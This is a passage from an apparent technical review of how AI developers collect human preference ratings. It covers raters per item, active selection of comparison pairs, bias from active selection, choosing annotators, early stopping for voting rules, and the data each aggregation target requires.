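| Toxic comments | 2,500 (1) | 1,000 (120) |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 1,000 (1) | 500 (80) |
| Offensive text, raters from 21 countries | 2,500 (2) | 1,000 (140) |
| Tweets about jobs, first question | 250 (1) | 250 (40) |
| Tweets about jobs, third question | 500 (100) | 250 (240) |

One or two raters per item were usually best for accuracy, whereas 40 or more were better for total variation. Korn and Welty (2026) summarise the work in *Building better AI benchmarks*. They advise adding items to measure agreement with the majority and adding raters to capture the range of opinion. They say the usual three to five raters are often too few, and recommend more than ten if disagreement matters.

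The largest numbers of raters per item are hard to treat as recommendations because they leave so few items. With 120 raters per item, 1,000 ratings cover only eight comments, and with 240, 250 ratings cover a single tweet. So few items are enough in the simulation because the noisy model is worse on every item. A real model could be worse at medical questions and better at poetry, and nobody could discover that from one item. The results also depend on the statistical criterion. At the same budgets, Pandita and colleagues found that the confidence interval for total variation was narrowest with between one and eight raters per item.

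Other studies also disagree about the best division. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) reports that, at a fixed budget, as many as 100 responses per item can make results more reproducible. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) finds that rating n documents once gives more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. The first result comes from simulations that account for the variation in responses to each item, which a single rating cannot show. The variance formula predicts the second result for averages.

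The simulations described so far treat ratings of different items as independent, although the same person usually rates many items. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, resampled real ratings while keeping track of the raters. In the data on toxic comments, the same raters judged batches of 20. Separating the models by accuracy took 500 ratings when the resampling ignored this, but 2,500 when whole batches were resampled. They tried only nine budgets, so the true increase could be anywhere from twofold to tenfold, but the formula for effective sample size also implies an increase.

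The best number of raters changed too. For a measure equivalent to total variation, it was 20 on the toxic comments when the researchers took batches into account and nine when they didn't. It was 120 in the earlier simulation, but the new one only went up to 100. Developers can therefore rely on the general advice more than on any particular number. None of these studies trained a reward model, which, unlike a test set, can share information between items.

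### Choosing informative pairs

So far, the developer has drawn pairs at random. Active selection instead uses the answers so far to decide what to ask next. For a reward model that scores responses with a weighted sum of features, Liu and colleagues give the information that one comparison adds about the weights:

P × (1 − P) × (table of products of the feature differences)

Here P is the predicted probability that the first response wins. The first factor is 0.25 when P is 50%, 0.09 when it is 90% and 0.01 when it is 99%. A comparison with P at 99% therefore adds about a twenty-fifth as much as an evenly balanced one with the same feature differences. Larger feature differences add more, as long as they don't make the result too predictable.

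Asking only about the most informative pair would repeat the same kind of question. A D-optimal design avoids this by choosing a set of pairs that maximises the determinant of the summed information matrix. With two features, asking four questions about the first gives a determinant of zero, because the answers contain no information about the second, while asking two questions about each gives a positive determinant.

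Another approach is to ask about the pair whose score difference is most uncertain given the data, which is different from choosing pairs with a predicted win rate near 50%. If two equal camps disagree about a pair, its win rate stays at 50% however many people answer, so a rule based only on P × (1 − P) would keep selecting that pair. A rule based on the remaining uncertainty would select other pairs once the win rate was well established.

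#### Swiss InfoGain and Borda–Copeland

Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, compared ways of choosing which pairs to compare among 100 simulated items. They measured how closely the estimated scores correlated with the items' true values. Their baseline drew pairs at random and fitted a Bradley–Terry model.

The paper's own method, Swiss InfoGain, resembles a Swiss chess tournament, in which players meet opponents with similar scores. After each round, it updates the items' ratings and chooses the pairs with the largest P × (1 − P), where P is the predicted probability that one item beats the other. Borda–Copeland compares every item with every other item and counts wins, which takes 4,950 comparisons for 100 items.

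One round of Borda–Copeland reached a correlation of about 0.96. Swiss InfoGain did better with fewer comparisons, and Borda–Copeland needed more than 15,000 comparisons to clearly overtake it. Random pairs with Bradley–Terry needed more than 17,500 to overtake Swiss InfoGain and about 20,000 to match Borda–Copeland.

The paper gives two figures for the number of comparisons Swiss InfoGain used. In one passage, most methods used around 550, a ninth of a full round of Borda–Copeland, but in a later one Swiss InfoGain needed just under 2,500 on average. The reported savings of 83% and 86% match the larger figure, so it seems more realistic that Swiss InfoGain used about half as many comparisons as one full round, rather than a ninth.

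The baseline may also be weak, because the published algorithm stops the Bradley–Terry fit after 20 small steps, which may be too few when each item has only about ten comparisons. Some of the difference could come from the fit rather than from the choice of pairs. Swiss InfoGain also needs the answers from each round before choosing the next pairs, whereas a developer can prepare random pairs in advance.

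Active selection has also helped in comparing language models. Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Which Prompts Make The Difference?*, ranked prompts by how much two models' answers differed, measured by the probabilities each model assigned to its own words. Ties were up to 54% less common among the top fifth of prompts than in a random selection. The developer gets more decisive votes, but they would exaggerate the difference between the models in ordinary use, because the selected prompts are those on which the models differ most.

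### Whether active selection biases the result

Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos gave every item one true value, shared by all the simulated annotators. When people differ, the ranking can depend on which pairs the developer collects. The table shows the fitted scores for the earlier example, in which A beats B 60% of the time, A beats C 55% and B beats C 90%. The scores assume unlimited answers, with C's score fixed at 0.

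| How the developer divides the comparisons | A–B | A–C | B–C | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.86 | 1.08 |
| In proportion to P × (1 − P), using the real win rates | 42% | 43% | 16% | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Mostly between the two highest scores | 80% | 10% | 10% | 1.12 | 0.82 |

Equal sampling ranks B first, but both kinds of active selection rank A first because they compare B with C less often, since the result is predictable. A tournament that pairs the closest scores would similarly concentrate on A and B.

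Either ranking is defensible, depending on the target, but a developer who switched to active selection only to save money would also have changed the voting rule.

The remedy is to record the probability of selecting each pair and weight its comparisons by the inverse of that probability. This restores the result of equal sampling, as long as every pair has some chance of selection, but it also reduces the saving. By a standard approximation, the weighted data would be about as informative as 81% of the original number of comparisons in the second row and 42% in the third.

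How much such a bias matters depends on what people will use the model for. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) derives a formula for how one more answer in a pooled dataset changes social welfare. The effect is the product of two factors: the difference between the person's real probability of choosing a response and the probability the pooled model predicts, and how much welfare changes when the model's weights move in the direction of that question. If someone chooses secular responses 90% of the time and the model predicts 60%, the first factor is 0.3. But if users never ask about anything where secularity matters, the second factor is close to zero and the error does little harm.

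Selecting pairs for informativeness ignores both factors. A developer could check for bias by spending perhaps a tenth of the budget on random pairs from real user prompts. If the ranking of responses based on these pairs differs from the ranking based on the full dataset by more than chance would explain, active selection has probably changed the result.

### Choosing whom to ask

The same methods can select annotators. Liu and colleagues describe models in which all annotators share one reward but each has their own β, which lets the developer send questions to the most reliable ones. The information from an answer is then proportional to β² × P × (1 − P).

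Selecting annotators for reliability becomes risky when people want different things. Suppose the pooled model scores one response in each pair 1 unit higher than the other. An annotator who agrees with the model on 90% of these pairs appears to have a β of 2.2, and one who agrees on 60% appears to have a β of 0.4. By the formula, an answer from the first is worth 11 times as much as one from the second. But the second annotator may be consistent and have unusual tastes. Selecting for reliability would then remove the minority from the data, and the pooled model would fit the remaining annotators even better. Asking the second annotator the same questions again would show whether they are careless.

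To protect a known minority, a developer should instead recruit more of its members than a random sample would contain. If a group makes up 5% of the population, a random sample of 10,000 people contains about 500 of its members, and the standard error of the group's win rate is 2.2 percentage points if the rate is near 50%. Recruiting 2,000 people from the group and 8,000 from everyone else reduces it to 1.1 points. The developer then has to weight the group at 5% when calculating the overall average. The standard error of that average rises only slightly, from 0.50 to 0.53 points.

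*Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) chooses whom to ask according to a stated welfare goal. An AI model first predicts everyone's choices, and real answers then replace some of the predictions. The paper measures how well the results represent people's choices on average, for a designated group, and for the 10% of people they represent worst. Whom it is best to ask can depend on the goal. To improve the average, it makes sense to ask where the AI's errors are largest overall, but to improve results for the worst-represented 10%, the developer has to find the individuals whose choices the AI predicts badly. The paper identifies this 10% separately for each method, so a better result for the group doesn't necessarily mean that the same people are better represented.

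### Stopping when the winner is certain

If a fixed group of people has to choose one response, the developer can stop asking questions as soon as no further answers could change the winner. *The Art of Calling the Winner by Asking Just Enough Questions* (Shah and Yu, 2026) studies this problem with questions that each ask one person for their next favourite response. It uses the competitive ratio, which is the worst-case ratio of the number of questions asked to the smallest number that would have been enough in hindsight.

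For plurality, the best possible competitive ratio is 2. If more than half of the people have not answered, they could all choose the same response other than the current leader, so no winner is certain until at least half have answered. Asking everyone for their first choice therefore takes at most twice the minimum number of questions.

The Borda count also depends on lower ranks. One of Shah and Yu's algorithms asks everybody for their first choice, then their second, and so on. After each round, it stops asking people who have already ranked every response that could still win. A different algorithm has a competitive ratio that grows at most in proportion to the square root of the number of responses. For any rule that always selects the Condorcet winner when there is one, the ratio grows in proportion to the number of responses.

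This is compatible with the earlier result that a single comparison per person is enough to find a Condorcet winner. That result assumes an unlimited population and accepts estimates, while Shah and Yu require certainty about a particular group. Their questions also take more work to answer. To name a favourite among ten responses, a person has to read all ten and make the equivalent of at least nine comparisons.

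### What each target requires

Developers should choose a target before dividing the budget, because a larger budget cannot make up for collecting the wrong kind of answer. If the target is average utility, the requirements depend on what the developer is willing to assume.

One option is to record how long each choice takes. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses these times to recover the population's average preference from anonymous comparisons. It relies on the drift–diffusion model from psychology, in which people accumulate evidence until it reaches a threshold, so strong preferences tend to produce quick choices. The method requires the threshold to be the same for everyone, but the developer can estimate it from the same data. With chatbot responses, differences in reading time could again distort the estimate.

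The table lists the minimum each person must provide when the number of people is unlimited and the developer assigns questions at random.

| Target | Least that each person provides | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Borda winner, Condorcet winner or maximal lottery | One comparison | The sample covers every pair that the rule needs |
| Response with the highest average utility | One comparison | Linear utilities with weight vectors of equal length and questions in every direction, or symmetric disagreement |
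| The same, using response times | One comparison and its duration | Choices follow the drift–diffusion model with a shared threshold |
| The same, without assumptions about how utilities vary | Repeated answers to the same comparison, more of them for smaller gaps | Known β and independent errors |
| Win rates within known groups | One comparison and the person's groups | Enough members of the smallest group |
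| Separating stable disagreement from random error | Two linked answers to the same comparison | Independent errors |
| High average utility with little inequality | Two linked comparisons of different pairs, or one graded answer | Linear utilities with weight vectors of equal length |
| Best set of several responses | Two linked comparisons in principle | The same, and possibly an impractical number of people |
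| Plurality winner among m responses | A first choice among all m, or m − 1 linked comparisons | None about how preferences vary, if people make no errors |
| A separate policy for each person | A few linked comparisons | Other annotators share the person's tastes |
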